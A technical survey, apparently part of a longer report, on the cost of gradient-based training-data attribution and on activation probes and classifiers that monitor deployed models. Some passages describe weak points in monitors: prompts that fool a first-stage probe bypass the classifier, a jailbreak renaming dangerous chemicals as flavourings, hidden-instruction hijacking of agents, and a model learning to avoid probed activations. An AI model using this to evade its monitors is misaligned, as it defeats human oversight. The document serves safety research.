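An analyst may want to know which training examples led a model to give a certain answer, or which of its weights matter most for a task. Answering either question requires gradients with respect to the weights instead of the activations. This only doubles the compute for the backward pass, but the resulting gradient is as large as the model, however short the text. For the reference model at 16-bit precision, that is 140 gigabytes.

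Tracing an answer to training data requires a separate gradient for each training example, because summing the gradients hides which examples mattered. *Sketching the Readout of Large Language Models for Scalable Data Attribution* (2026) estimates that storing the gradients for 10,000 examples takes roughly 140 terabytes for a model with 7 billion parameters. The reference model would need ten times as much.

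### Influence functions

An influence function estimates how a model's behaviour would change if its developers removed one training example and retrained it. Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought the idea from statistics to machine learning in 2017. The analyst chooses a number f to explain, such as the loss on a particular answer. If ℓᵢ is the loss on training example i, the example's score is

influence of example i = ∇fᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓᵢ

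Both gradients are with respect to the weights. H is the Hessian of the average training loss, which describes how sharply the loss curves as the weights move. Without H⁻¹, the score would be a plain dot product, which is large when the two gradients point the same way. H⁻¹ accounts for how far the weights would move if one training example were removed. The best value of a weight can shift a long way where the loss is nearly flat, but it hardly shifts where the loss curves sharply.

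Suppose a model has two weights, with curvatures of 10 and 0.5, and the gradient of f is (1, 1). Example A has the gradient (3, 0) and example B has the gradient (0, 1). Their dot products with the gradient of f are 3 and 1, so A seems to matter more. Dividing by the curvatures gives 3/10 = 0.3 for A and 1/0.5 = 2 for B, which reverses the order.

The correction makes a large difference. In *LoRIF*, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) retrained GPT-2 small on random halves of its training data and compared the results with several methods' predictions. With the same amount of stored gradient data, the rank correlation between predictions and results was 0.31 with a curvature term and 0.06 without one.

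For the reference model, H would have about 5 × 10²¹ entries. It may also have no inverse, because the curvature can be zero in some directions. Researchers therefore add a small constant λ, called damping, to the curvature in every direction. In the example, a λ of 0.5 would reduce B's score from 2 to 1 and leave A's almost unchanged.

### Factored curvature

K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) makes H manageable by ignoring interactions between weight matrices. At one token, the gradient for a weight matrix is the product of two vectors: the matrix's input and the gradient at its output. K-FAC stores the average products of pairs of input coordinates in one table and of pairs of output-gradient coordinates in another, then uses the two tables in place of the matrix's full curvature. One of the reference model's feed-forward matrices has 8,192 inputs and 28,672 outputs. Its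 exact curvature has 5.5 × 10¹⁶ entries, while the two tables have 890 million between them, and K-FAC can invert each table separately.

K-FAC assumes that inputs and output gradients vary independently. EK-FAC, the eigenvalue-corrected version, keeps K-FAC's directions but measures the curvature along each one directly from the gradients. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) was the first work to use EK-FAC for influence functions, on models with up to 52 billion parameters. Because of the computation required, these models were smaller than the AI assistant whose responses the paper studied.

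If every weight matrix in the reference model has its own pair of full-size tables, the tables still contain about 250 billion numbers, three and a half times the number of weights. EK-FAC also doesn't make it practical to store a gradient for each example, so software normally recomputes the training gradients for every new batch of queries. In Li and colleagues' test on GPT-2 small, scoring 487 queries against 233,000 training sequences took 20 hours.

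### Projecting the gradients

The other main economy is to shrink each gradient before storing it. The software adds up the gradient's entries with random signs, repeats this with different signs, and keeps only the sums. In the following example, the signs are (+, +, −, +) for the first sum and (+, −, +, +) for the second:

| | Gradient | First sum | Second sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query | (4, 2, 0, 1) | 7 | 3 |
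| Example A | (3, 2, 1, 0) | 4 | 2 |
| Example B | (1, −2, 3, 0) | −4 | 6 |

The true dot product of the query with A is 16, and the estimate from the sums is (7 × 4 + 3 × 2)/2 = 17. For B, the true value is 0 and the estimate is −5. Neither estimate is exact, but A still ranks far above B.

For two unrelated gradients, the typical error is the product of their lengths divided by √k, where k is the number of sums, so more sums reduce the error. With 4,096 sums, the error is 1.6 per cent of that product, whether the original gradients had a million entries or 70 billion. By the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, which *Linear-Time Demonstration Selection for In-Context Learning via Gradient Estimation* (2025) applies to gradients, the number of sums needed for a whole collection grows only with the logarithm of the number of gradients in it.

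Most software separately projects the inputs and output gradients of each weight matrix, for instance to 64 numbers each, and then multiplies them to get 64 × 64 = 4,096 numbers without forming the full gradient. The reference model has 560 weight matrices in its layers, so one example takes 4.6 megabytes instead of 140 gigabytes. But the 4,096 numbers are no longer independent. If two examples have the same input at a matrix and unrelated output gradients, the typical error is 1/√64, or about 12 per cent.

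Preserving dot products also isn't enough to preserve influence scores, because computing the scores requires inverting the projected curvature, which can magnify small errors. *A Unified Theory of Random Projection for Influence Functions* (Hu, Hu et al., 2026) proves that without damping, the projection needs at least as many dimensions as there are directions with nonzero curvature. In a large model, that is typically about the number of training examples, which is too many for the projection to be useful.

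With damping, the required projection size depends on the effective dimension, where a direction with curvature c counts as c/(c + λ). Suppose three directions have curvatures of 100, 10 and 1, and a thousand more have 0.001. With a λ of 1, the effective dimension is 3.4. Stronger damping allows a smaller projection but moves the scores closer to plain dot products, so shrinking the projection this way eventually loses the benefit of the curvature term.

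### Smaller gradients at 70 billion parameters

Li and colleagues reduced storage further by approximating each projected matrix as the product of two vectors, so a 64 × 64 matrix takes 128 numbers instead of 4,096. They tested this on Apertus-70B, an open model with 70 billion parameters, with 3.8 million fine-tuning examples of up to 512 tokens. Building the index took 186 to 200 hours on two H200 GPUs. The smaller version of the index took up 334 GiB, and running 1,000 queries on it took 222 seconds. The same number of queries took 844 seconds on a version four times as large.

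The larger index found examples that had more influence on the model's answer. Li and colleagues took one further training step on the top-ranked examples and measured how much more probable the answer became. The gain was 0.39 per cent with the larger index, 0.26 per cent with the smaller one, and 0.18 per cent with an earlier method that stored more data than either.

These figures are for fine-tuning data. Indexing requires a forward and a backward pass over every example, so indexing the reference model's whole pretraining set would take about two thirds of the compute used for pretraining. The index for 15 trillion tokens would take up 2.8 petabytes at the smaller index's 94 kilobytes per 512 tokens.

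Choosing the stored directions carefully can work better than choosing them at random. Heo, Rosser and Kim (2026), in *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection*, keep the directions in which curvature-corrected training gradients vary most and store only the sign of each coordinate, plus one scale per matrix. For a 32-billion-parameter model, this reduces a gradient from 62.4 gigabytes to 116 kilobytes. On GPT-2, their method predicted the results of retraining better than other compression methods that used 16 times as much storage. Retraining the larger models would have taken too much compute, so for those they could only check the method's agreement with EK-FAC, which is itself an approximation.

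An even simpler option is to keep the gradients of a few weight matrices and discard the rest. Hinterleitner (2025), in *Select or Project?*, used gradients from a 1.2-billion-parameter model to match paraphrased texts to the original training examples. Selecting less than 5 per cent of the weights worked better than both random projection and the full gradient. However, matching a paraphrase to its original is much easier than finding the training examples that caused an answer. When the queries were texts generated by the model, gradients from single weight matrices did little better on average than guessing.

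### The dattri-LLM benchmarks

*dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a software library for this kind of attribution and compares it with three others. The library can store a gradient as two factors, the inputs and the output gradients at each token, instead of multiplying them together. For the reference model's feed-forward matrices, the factors take less space than the full gradient for texts of up to about 6,400 tokens. Comparing two examples in this form requires comparing every pair of tokens, which is slow for long texts. The library therefore estimates the FLOPs for both forms and uses the one that needs fewer.

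The speed test used Qwen models on four H200 GPUs with 141 gigabytes of memory each. The table shows how many 512-token training sequences each library processed per second with EK-FAC.

| Model size | dattri-LLM | LogIX | Kronfluence | Bergson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 337 | 49.9 | 8.3 | 2.9 |
| 3 billion | 116 | 25.6 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 7 billion | 83.9 | 24.2 | Out of memory | 0.5 |
| 14 billion | 38.6 | 12.2 | Out of memory | Out of memory |
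| 32 billion | 16.1 | 6.9 | Out of memory | Out of memory |
| 72 billion | 7.2 | Out of memory | Out of memory | Out of memory |
| 110 billion | 5.6 | Out of memory | Out of memory | Out of memory |

At the 72-billion-parameter rate, a million sequences would take about 39 hours. LogIX runs only up to 32 billion parameters because it needs a complete copy of the model on each GPU. Kronfluence and Bergson reach their limits at smaller sizes because they use full-size curvature matrices, while dattri-LLM and LogIX project to 64 × 64. Because those two use the same projection size, comparing them is the fairest test of the software itself. dattri-LLM was 3.8 times as fast as LogIX on average for K-FAC and EK-FAC.

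Projection also explains most of the memory saving. At 3 billion parameters and one sequence at a time, K-FAC used 12.9 gigabytes in dattri-LLM, 61.8 in Kronfluence, 90.8 in Bergson and 8.2 in LogIX. In a separate test on a 410-million-parameter model, dattri-LLM also used full-size tables. It was still the fastest, but it needed 19 gigabytes, compared with 12 for Kronfluence.

To measure fidelity, Liu, Zhou and colleagues trained three models on 512 short sequences, then repeated the training 50 times, leaving out a different sequence each time. The next table gives the rank correlation between predicted and actual changes in loss, and the time to score 64 queries on one B200 GPU. AdamW-influence follows an example's effect through later training updates, so it needs records from the training run.

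| Method in dattri-LLM | GPT-2, 124 million | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | OLMo-3, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC, projected | 0.70 in 15 s | 0.42 in 50 s | 0.30 in 126 s |
| EK-FAC, full size | 0.66 in 17 s | 0.43 in 447 s | 0.40 in 3,444 s |
| AdamW-influence, 512 weights per layer | 0.68 in 10 s | 0.53 in 51 s | 0.44 in 73 s |
| AdamW-influence, 8,192 weights per layer | 0.76 in 28 s | 0.64 in 103 s | 0.63 in 170 s |
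| AdamW-influence, all weights | 0.85 in 1,137 s | Out of memory | Out of memory |

(The two middle versions of AdamW-influence average the scores from ten random selections of that size.)

On the 7-billion-parameter model, full-size EK-FAC took 27 times as long as the projected version and raised the correlation from 0.30 to 0.40. AdamW-influence reached 0.63 in a twentieth of the time of full-size EK-FAC, so records of the training run helped more than a detailed estimate of the curvature. Someone who has only the finished weights can't use AdamW-influence, because it needs those records.

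Projected EK-FAC gets less accurate from left to right, but the three models come from different families, so size may not be the reason. Each training run also had only 16 updates, so these tests were much smaller than tracing an answer through millions of examples.

### A gradient-based mask that lost to a random one

Weight gradients can also be used to rank the weights themselves. The usual method averages the absolute value of each weight's gradient over sample texts and treats the weights with the highest averages as the most important. *Static Gradient Attribution Underperforms a Density-Matched Random Mask on Loss-Based Forgetting* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports the time and memory this takes on Qwen2.5-3B. Scoring all 3.1 billion weights took 585 seconds and 13.8 gigabytes. The weights and their gradients, which are equally large, took up about 90 per cent of that memory.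 A score that needs no backward pass took 12 seconds and 7.4 gigabytes, but on a sample of fine-tuning weights its ranking had almost nothing in common with the gradient ranking.

Their main experiment, from October 2026, used a much smaller mask. They fine-tuned the model on five tasks in a row with LoRA, which adds a small trained matrix to each frozen one, formed by multiplying two thin matrices, A and B. Training could change only 10 per cent of the numbers in B, about 1.65 million, chosen either by gradient score or at random. Scoring took one pass over 64 sample texts and about 0.7 gigabytes of temporary memory, so the 585 seconds and 13.8 gigabytes do not apply to this mask.

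The random mask led to less forgetting in all seven repetitions. By the end of the sequence, the loss on earlier tasks rose by an average of 0.29 with the random mask and 0.45 with the gradient mask. The model fitted each new task better with the gradient mask, so that mask may have included weights that strongly affect the output. Changing those weights could also do more damage to what the model had already learned.

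This result is narrow. About four fifths of the difference came from one medical task. On the two tasks where the researchers could compare accuracy, the gradient mask was ahead by 0.9 percentage points (95 per cent interval −2.9 to 4.8). A single run with the tasks in reverse order reduced forgetting to about a quarter for every mask, a much larger effect than the choice of mask had. A second model, Phi-2, gave the same ordering of masks in four repetitions, but the main tests all used one task order and a mask fixed before training. The experiment gives good reason to compare gradient masks with random ones of the same size. It doesn't test whether gradients identify the weights behind a particular behaviour, and it has no bearing on influence functions.

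### Investigating after the fact

Training-data attribution suits investigations that begin after someone notices a problem. *Follow the Gradient* (2026), for example, uses compressed gradients to trace a loss of safety back to training documents. The developer builds an index once for each set of weights and can then reuse it for any number of questions.

Live use would be much harder. Li and colleagues processed 1,000 queries in 222 seconds, but a single query would still take much of that time because the index has to be read and prepared either way. The gradient also can't be computed until the response is finished, and the result is a list of training examples, which doesn't show whether the response is harmful.

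The list also needs checking. On Apertus-70B, a language model rated the top-ranked example's relevance to each query at an average of 2.9 out of 5. An investigator can test the most promising examples by removing them and repeating the fine-tuning, but this takes far too long while a user waits for an answer.

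## Evidence from live monitoring and serving engines

Developers monitor the activations of models that serve the public, but the published systems use probes, which need no gradients when they run. A probe takes activations the model has already computed, multiplies them by learned weights, and adds up the results to get a score. On the reference model, a linear probe that reads every layer takes 1.3 million FLOPs per token, about a hundred-thousandth of a forward pass.

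The main alternative is a second language model that reads the conversation as text. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng et al., 2025) estimates that screening Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.5 Haiku adds about 25 per cent to the cost of running Sonnet.

### Anthropic's cheap monitors

The 2025 Anthropic study tested probes against classifiers of several sizes on recognising prompts that seek help with biological weapons. A probe that averaged the activations over the whole prompt did worse than the smallest classifier, because a few dangerous words hardly change the average of a long prompt. A better version scored each token separately, smoothed the scores with a moving average and took the highest value. It was at least as accurate as a classifier that uses 2 per cent of the main model's compute. Retraining a copy of the model's last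 layer as a classifier worked about as well as a separate classifier that uses 25 per cent of the main model's compute.

The researchers also tested a two-stage design, in which the probe checks every prompt and passes only the doubtful ones to a classifier that uses more compute. If the probe uses c₁ compute per prompt, the classifier uses c₂ and a fraction f of prompts reaches the classifier, the average compute per prompt is c₁ + f × c₂. Suppose the probe uses 0.1 per cent of the main model's compute and the classifier is as large as the main model. Passing on 5 per cent of prompts then takes 5.1 per cent of the main model's compute, compared with 100 per cent for classifying every prompt. In the tests, this design cut compute more than tenfold without a significant loss of accuracy.

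All of these tests ran offline on saved prompts, and the people who wrote the attacks were trying to beat other classifiers. A two-stage system also gives attackers a new target, because a prompt that fools the probe never reaches the classifier.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) then ran a similar system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 throughout December 2025. Their probe reads all the model's layers and monitors both the prompt and the response. It passed about 5.5 per cent of traffic to a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then combined the two scores, with slightly more weight on the probe's, and flagged 0.05 per cent of queries.

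The system used about a fortieth of the compute of an earlier one that ran a classifier on every exchange. The probe accounts for only part of that saving. Sending only 5.5 per cent of traffic to the classifier would reduce the compute about eighteenfold, and much of the rest comes from a newer classifier that needs about a third of the compute of the old one.

In 1,736 hours of attempts to break the system, testers found one serious vulnerability. No attack got answers to all eight target questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. Averaging the probe's score with a classifier's stopped more attacks than averaging two classifiers' scores, because the probe and the classifier made less similar mistakes than the two classifiers did.

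The traffic figures come from a shadow deployment, in which the system scored real conversations without changing the responses. They measure compute and alarm rate under real conditions, but the evidence on attacks comes from hired testers.

### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) studied probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained the probes on activations from Gemini 2.5 Flash and compared them with Gemini models that read the same prompts as text. The test error is a weighted average in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack.

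| Monitor | Test error | Missed multi-turn attacks | Missed attacks in long prompts | Missed known jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.04% | 14% | 6% | 9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.21% | 21% | 13% | 11% |
| Selected probe | 2.64% | 26% | 3% | 2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 3.71% | 27% | 55% | 11% |
| Linear probe, averaged over the prompt | 6.18% | 63% | 99% | 70% |

The selected probe uses less than a ten-thousandth of the compute of the language models. It does better than Flash on long prompts and known jailbreaks, but worse on attacks that unfold over several turns. It also missed 42 per cent of attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had disguised as stories, compared with 21 per cent for Flash. According to a caption in the paper, the probe performs better than language models, but its overall error is higher than that of both Flash and Pro.

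The simple linear probe failed on long prompts because averaging hides a short harmful passage, as Anthropic had already found. The selected probe averages over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest average. This let the researchers train it on short prompts alone, whereas training on long prompts took 22 times as much compute.

A two-stage version passed about 8 per cent of prompts to Flash and had a lower error than either monitor alone, though the error bars overlap. Kramár and colleagues report a similar gain with about a fiftieth of Flash's compute. If all prompts took equal compute, passing on 8 per cent would use about a twelfth, so probably either the two figures describe different thresholds or the doubtful prompts passed to Flash were shorter than average.

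Google has deployed probes against misuse in public versions of Gemini, and Kramár and colleagues say their findings informed that deployment. They don't say that the two-stage version is in use. Their tests cover only prompts, and they found that attacks adapted to the monitor still often succeed.

### What a probe costs inside a serving engine

Probes add very few FLOPs, but serving engines add delays that FLOP counts don't include. The most detailed measurement comes from the company Reflection AI, in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026). They built a probe with about 350,000 parameters for Beam, a mixture-of-experts model with 23 billion active parameters. The probe keeps a running summary of the conversation and updates it at every token, using about 0.0015 per cent as many FLOPs per token as Beam.

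The probe was tested on four GPUs in the serving engine SGLang, which released each generated token only after the token's score had arrived. With 64 users, and with the probe sharing one of the four GPUs, throughput fell by 4.8 per cent, about 3,000 times the probe's share of FLOPs. The median wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Moving the probe to a fifth GPU cut the throughput loss to 0.6 per cent, but throughput per GPU was about 20 per cent lower than without the probe. Sharing is therefore the better use of hardware unless one extra GPU can score tokens for several engines.

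Other measurements are lower:

- In the *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), a probe on the model Ling-3.0-flash slowed each generated token by less than 0.5 per cent with 1 to 32 simultaneous requests. Checking the prompt as well delayed the first token by 0.9 to 2.3 per cent.
- *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) gives 0.69 milliseconds for a single reading of all layers at the end of the prompt in Llama-3.3-70B, which has the reference model's width and depth. A modern GPU could do the arithmetic in a few nanoseconds, so nearly all of that time goes into collecting the activations.
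- Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, measured only the capture of one layer's activations in a 7-billion-parameter model. It added 0.067 per cent with a batch of eight and no detectable delay with a batch of one.

Gao's figure leaves out the probe and any decision based on its score, which explains much of the difference from Reflection AI's figure. Copying activations takes very little time, but holding back every token until a monitor approves it can cause a noticeable delay.

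Alfano and colleagues' probe detected 93.1 per cent of harmful passages in long sessions where a model used tools, while the language model Kimi K3 detected 72.7 per cent by reading the text. The researchers set both to flag at most 5 per cent of harmless validation sessions. The probe had an advantage because they trained it on more than a million labelled passages of the same kind, while Kimi K3 worked from written instructions. On short, isolated requests, language models did better at low false-alarm rates.

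| Monitor | Compared with a separate classifier | Extent of use |
|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues, 2025 | As accurate as one with 2% of the model's compute | Offline tests |
| Cunningham and colleagues, 2026 | A fortieth of the compute, with a second stage | Shadow deployment on Claude traffic |
| Kramár and colleagues | Slightly higher error at under 1/10,000 of the cost | Findings informed probes deployed in Gemini |
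| Alfano and colleagues | More harmful passages detected | Serving benchmark and replayed attacks |

### How many harmless examples an alarm needs

A monitor raises an alarm when its score crosses a threshold, so the operator needs to know how often harmless conversations will cross it. Suppose the operator scores m independent harmless cases and sets the threshold at the highest score. If the true false-alarm rate at that threshold were above 5 per cent, the chance that none of the m cases exceeded it would be below 0.95ᵐ. Since 0.95ᵐ first falls below 5 per cent at m = 59, Gao gives 59 cases as the minimum for a 5 per cent limit on the false-alarm rate at 95 per cent confidence. A 10 per cent limit needs 29 cases. By the same formula, a limit of 0.05 per cent, the rate at which Anthropic's system flagged traffic, needs about 6,000.

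The cases have to be independent, so ten attempts at one task count as one case. Repeated checks also raise the chance of a false alarm. If each check has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm and a conversation involves ten independent checks, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40 per cent. A monitor that runs at every token therefore needs a limit on the false-alarm rate for the whole conversation.

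Gao's tests show that a probe can rank runs well and still be a poor alarm. On a benchmark of attempts to hijack an agent with hidden instructions, one probe had an AUROC of 0.92, meaning it scored a harmful run above a harmless one 92 per cent of the time. At the threshold for 5 per cent false alarms, it detected none of the 38 harmful runs. Other probes had thresholds set for at most 10 per cent false alarms, but their false-alarm rate on new tasks was 19 to 20 per cent.

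The same limits would apply to alarms based on gradients or lens scores. Compute wouldn't prevent an operator from collecting enough examples. On the reference model, computing one gradient for each of 6,000 texts of 1,500 tokens would take about two hours on a single H100 at 40 per cent of its peak speed.

### Capturing activations in vLLM

vLLM is a widely used open-source serving engine. Khatri (2026), in *Undercurrent*, describes a library that runs probes inside it, and explains why ordinary interpretability software doesn't work there.

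vLLM combines the tokens of many users in each forward pass to keep the GPU busy. One step might process three tokens of Alice's prompt and the newest token from each of Bob's and Carol's responses, so every layer receives a matrix with five rows. In the next step, Alice's prompt may contribute only two rows, Carol's response may have finished, and Bob's token will be in a different row. The activations aren't labeled, so Undercurrent reads the scheduler's records at every step to work out each row's user and token position.

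Capturing the right activations from vLLM is also difficult. In Llama-family models, vLLM delays adding a layer's output to the residual stream to combine the addition with the next normalisation. Software that reads only the layer's first output therefore gets the feed-forward block's contribution instead of the full residual-stream vector. Undercurrent adds the two parts itself, and must do so quickly because vLLM soon overwrites both. It also can't use a common optimisation in which the GPU replays a recorded sequence of operations, because the replay skips the code that captures activations.

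A probe can check activations with a blocking check, which pauses generation until the probe returns a result, or a background check, which puts the activations in a queue and lets generation continue. Because all the users share one forward pass, a blocking check that waits 250 milliseconds for one user's result delays the others by 250 milliseconds as well. Even with a blocking check, vLLM can stop a response only at the next step, so at least one more token gets through.

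Khatri tested GPT-2 on a laptop with a background probe that took about twice as long to run as the model took to generate a token. Discarding activations when the probe's queue was full left generation unaffected, but the probe processed only about half of them. Making generation wait for space in the queue cut throughput by half. Khatri reports no measurements of the overhead on a GPU.

### Why gradients are harder to add

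Gradients are difficult to compute in a serving engine because the engine no longer has the values the backward pass needs. Batching several users together is not itself an obstacle. In a dense model, one user's tokens never influence another's, so a backward pass from the sum of one logit per user would give each user's gradient separately.

A serving engine keeps the keys and values of earlier tokens and reuses the memory that held almost everything else. On the reference model, saving everything a gradient needs for one 1,500-token conversation would take 22 gigabytes, enough for the key-value caches of about 45 such conversations. The operator would also have to save this data for every response that might later need a gradient, before knowing which ones will.

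Another obstacle is that serving engines use GPU programs written only for inference. These programs often overwrite their inputs, as in the example from vLLM, and many have no corresponding program for the backward pass. Engines also turn off the record-keeping that training software uses to compute gradients, and they often split a model across GPUs in ways designed only for generation.

The practical solution is to save the text and replay it on a separate copy of the model in software that supports gradients. Replaying takes another forward pass but leaves the serving engine alone. The extra copy needs another 140 gigabytes for the reference model's weights.

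The replay won't reproduce the original activations exactly, because GPUs round differently when the batch size or precision changes. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) tested the effect on probes in three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Changing the batch size or precision altered 0.076 per cent of the probes' verdicts on prompts. During generation it altered 2.8 per cent, mostly because rounding had led the model to write different words. A replay avoids those changes in wording because it uses the recorded text. Khatri didn't test gradients, which may be more sensitive to rounding.

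### Three ways to run gradients on live traffic

The following compute figures for the reference model are calculated from the operation counts, not measured. They assume a 1,000-token prompt and a 500-token response, which together take 210 trillion FLOPs to process and generate.

| Scheme | Extra FLOPs per response | Increase over serving alone |
|---|---|---|
| One gradient for every finished response | 420 trillion | 200% |
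| One gradient for 1% of finished responses | 4.2 trillion on average | 2% |
| One gradient for every generated token | 88 quadrillion | 42,000% |

**One gradient per finished response** takes a replayed forward pass and a backward pass, each over the full 1,500 tokens. An operator who checked every response this way would need about three times the compute of serving alone. Activation checkpointing would save memory but add another forward pass, raising the total to about four times. If the engine had reused a cached prompt, serving would have taken less compute, so the proportional increase would be larger.

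The gradient explains only one number, such as the total log-probability of the response or the score of a probe. Integrated gradients with 50 steps would bring the increase to 10,000 per cent.

Checking 1 per cent of responses brings the compute used for checking down to 2 per cent. A random sample misses most isolated incidents but is better at catching repeated misuse. If the same problem occurs in 300 responses, the sample has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them, though the gradient still has to reveal the problem.

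A probe can choose which responses to compute gradients for better than random selection can. If it forwarded 5.5 per cent of traffic, as Anthropic's did, computing gradients for all of those responses would add 11 per cent to compute. Computing them only for the 0.05 per cent of traffic that the whole system flagged would add 0.1 per cent.

Computing **one gradient per generated token** quickly becomes impractical, because the compute grows roughly with the square of the response's length once the response is much longer than the prompt. For a 10,000-token response to the same prompt, a realistic length for a model that writes out its reasoning, it would take about 5,500 times the compute of serving the response. Computing a gradient only once every 100 tokens would still add about 530 per cent to the compute of serving the 500-token response.

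Attribution without gradients can still take a lot of compute. *TPA* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) replays a finished response in one forward pass to detect claims that the supplied documents don't support. It divides each token's probability among seven sources, including the user's question, the documents and the feed-forward blocks. This avoids the backward pass but applies the output matrix twice in every layer. On the reference model, applying the matrix that often would take about 2.4 times the compute of a forward pass for each response token. Together with the replay, it would increase compute by about 180 per cent, nearly as much as a gradient would.

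### Latency

A scheme can take a lot of compute without making users wait, because an operator can run it on other machines after sending the response. The result then arrives too late to stop that response, but it can still help the operator suspend an account, start an investigation or improve a probe.

To block a harmful response, the operator has to hold it until the check finishes. At 40 per cent of peak speed, eight H100s could replay the 1,500-token text and compute the gradient in about 0.13 seconds. Waiting for the response to end causes a longer delay. At 50 tokens per second, a user would see nothing for 10 seconds instead of reading the first words almost at once.

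This matters less when the model acts as an agent. A command to delete a file or send a payment has no effect until the surrounding software carries it out, so the operator can wait for the complete command and check it first. An extra 0.13 seconds is then hardly noticeable. But an agent's context is often much longer than 1,500 tokens. The test sessions in Alfano and colleagues' study had a median length of about 19,000 tokens, which would take at least 1.7 seconds on the same hardware. Each check in a session would need a new backward pass over the text so far.

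Computing a gradient at every token would slow generation. With 1,000 tokens of context, one backward pass takes about 44 milliseconds on the eight H100s. A server with 64 users would need 64 backward passes at each step, which would add about 2.8 seconds to the wait for each token.

Two-stage monitoring limits the longer delay to a small share of traffic. The probe produces its score almost as soon as the model generates the token, and only the conversations the probe flags wait for the classifier or gradient computation.

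### Training a cheap stand-in

An alternative is to compute compute-intensive attributions for a sample of examples and train a small model to predict them. Kang, Han and colleagues (2026) did this for models that reason about images in *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model*. They wanted users to see, while the model was still writing, which part of an image each reasoning step relied on.

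The method typically divides the image into 16 to 128 regions. To measure a region's true effect, it prevents the model from attending to that region and records how much the probability of the generated words falls. The stand-in is a linear formula that predicts this effect from each head's attention to the region. It has one weight per head, or 1,152 weights for a model with 32 layers of 36 heads.

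Kang and colleagues trained it on 2,000 examples, hiding 32 random combinations of regions in each. This took about 4.5 hours on one GPU. With Qwen3-VL-8B, the results were as follows:

| Method | Seconds per 10 tokens | Predicting the effect of hidden regions | Effect of removing the top five regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average attention | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| Input gradient | 2.80 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
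| AttnLRP, a modified backward pass | 2.60 | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| Learned stand-in | 0.024 | 0.72 | 1.00 |

Higher is better in the last two columns. The stand-in was more than 100 times as fast as the gradient methods and at least as accurate. It was trained to make the same kind of prediction that the first accuracy measure tests, so its result on the second is stronger evidence.

The training needs no gradients. With the same recipe and 1,000-token texts, the reference model's 64,000 forward passes would take about six H100-hours, compared with 100 for fitting the default Jacobian lens. Using the stand-in would require attention weights, which current attention software never stores in full. Recomputing them at 1,000 tokens of context would add about 1 per cent to the compute for each generated token.

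The main weakness of using a stand-in for oversight is that it has learned from past examples. Kang and colleagues trained theirs only on cases where the model answered correctly, but a monitor matters most when something unusual happens. They tested it on models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, attributing words to parts of an image. They did not test it on long text prompts or on the effects of internal components.

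Alfano and colleagues trained their probe to predict, from activations, labels that a language model had generated offline. The language model labelled each passage by working through a series of policy questions, which took several calls per passage. A developer could instead generate the labels offline with gradient methods and keep only the probe for live use. The probe would then inherit any errors in the gradient method, such as those found in experiments on attribution patching.

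### Whether runtime oversight needs gradients

No published account appears to describe a developer computing gradients or running a Jacobian lens on live traffic. The known uses are offline. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, for example, uses lenses to look for backdoors by comparing a model before and after fine-tuning. Developers don't disclose all their monitoring, so some may use these methods on live traffic without reporting it.

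The argument for inspecting a model's internals at runtime is that monitoring its text has limits. A model's written reasoning can reveal misconduct that its answers and actions hide, but Alfano and colleagues note that this signal is imperfect and can become less reliable if developers train the model against the monitor. Users can also make the text misleading. In one attack on Anthropic's older classifiers, attackers had the model refer to dangerous chemicals as food flavourings, so a classifier that saw only the response did not flag it. The model's activations must still represent what the words stand for, so a monitor that reads them has something to detect.

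Probes already use this advantage, and on some tasks they perform about as well as much larger text monitors. In *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations*, Meyoyan and Del Corro (2026) added a 35-million-parameter probe to a 3-billion-parameter model. On a safety benchmark, the probe had an F1 score (which combines missed cases and false alarms) of 88.6, compared with 88.9 for a separate 7-billion-parameter model. Gradients would have to add something to that result to justify using at least 100,000 times as much compute per response as a linear probe.

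Gradients could help explain why an agent took a flagged action. Suppose an agent tries to delete a company's files. A probe can detect that the action looks harmful, but not whether the idea came from the user or from instructions hidden in a web page the agent had read. A gradient from the command back to the earlier text could help distinguish the two. The operator needs only one gradient per flagged response, which adds little to the total compute.

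Each probe also needs labelled examples of the behaviour it is meant to detect. A Jacobian lens could help because it can show a concept for which nobody has trained a probe. Once a developer has fitted the lens, checking a list of watched tokens takes no gradients and almost no compute. But the lens's false-alarm rate on real traffic is unknown, and the operator would still have to set thresholds using thousands of harmless conversations.

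The evidence for probes mostly concerns people misusing a model, where developers can collect or generate many examples. It is much less informative about a model that tries to mislead its overseers. Alfano and colleagues list whether their probe would work on such a model as an open question, particularly if developers use its scores in training, since the model might then learn to avoid the activations that the probe detects.
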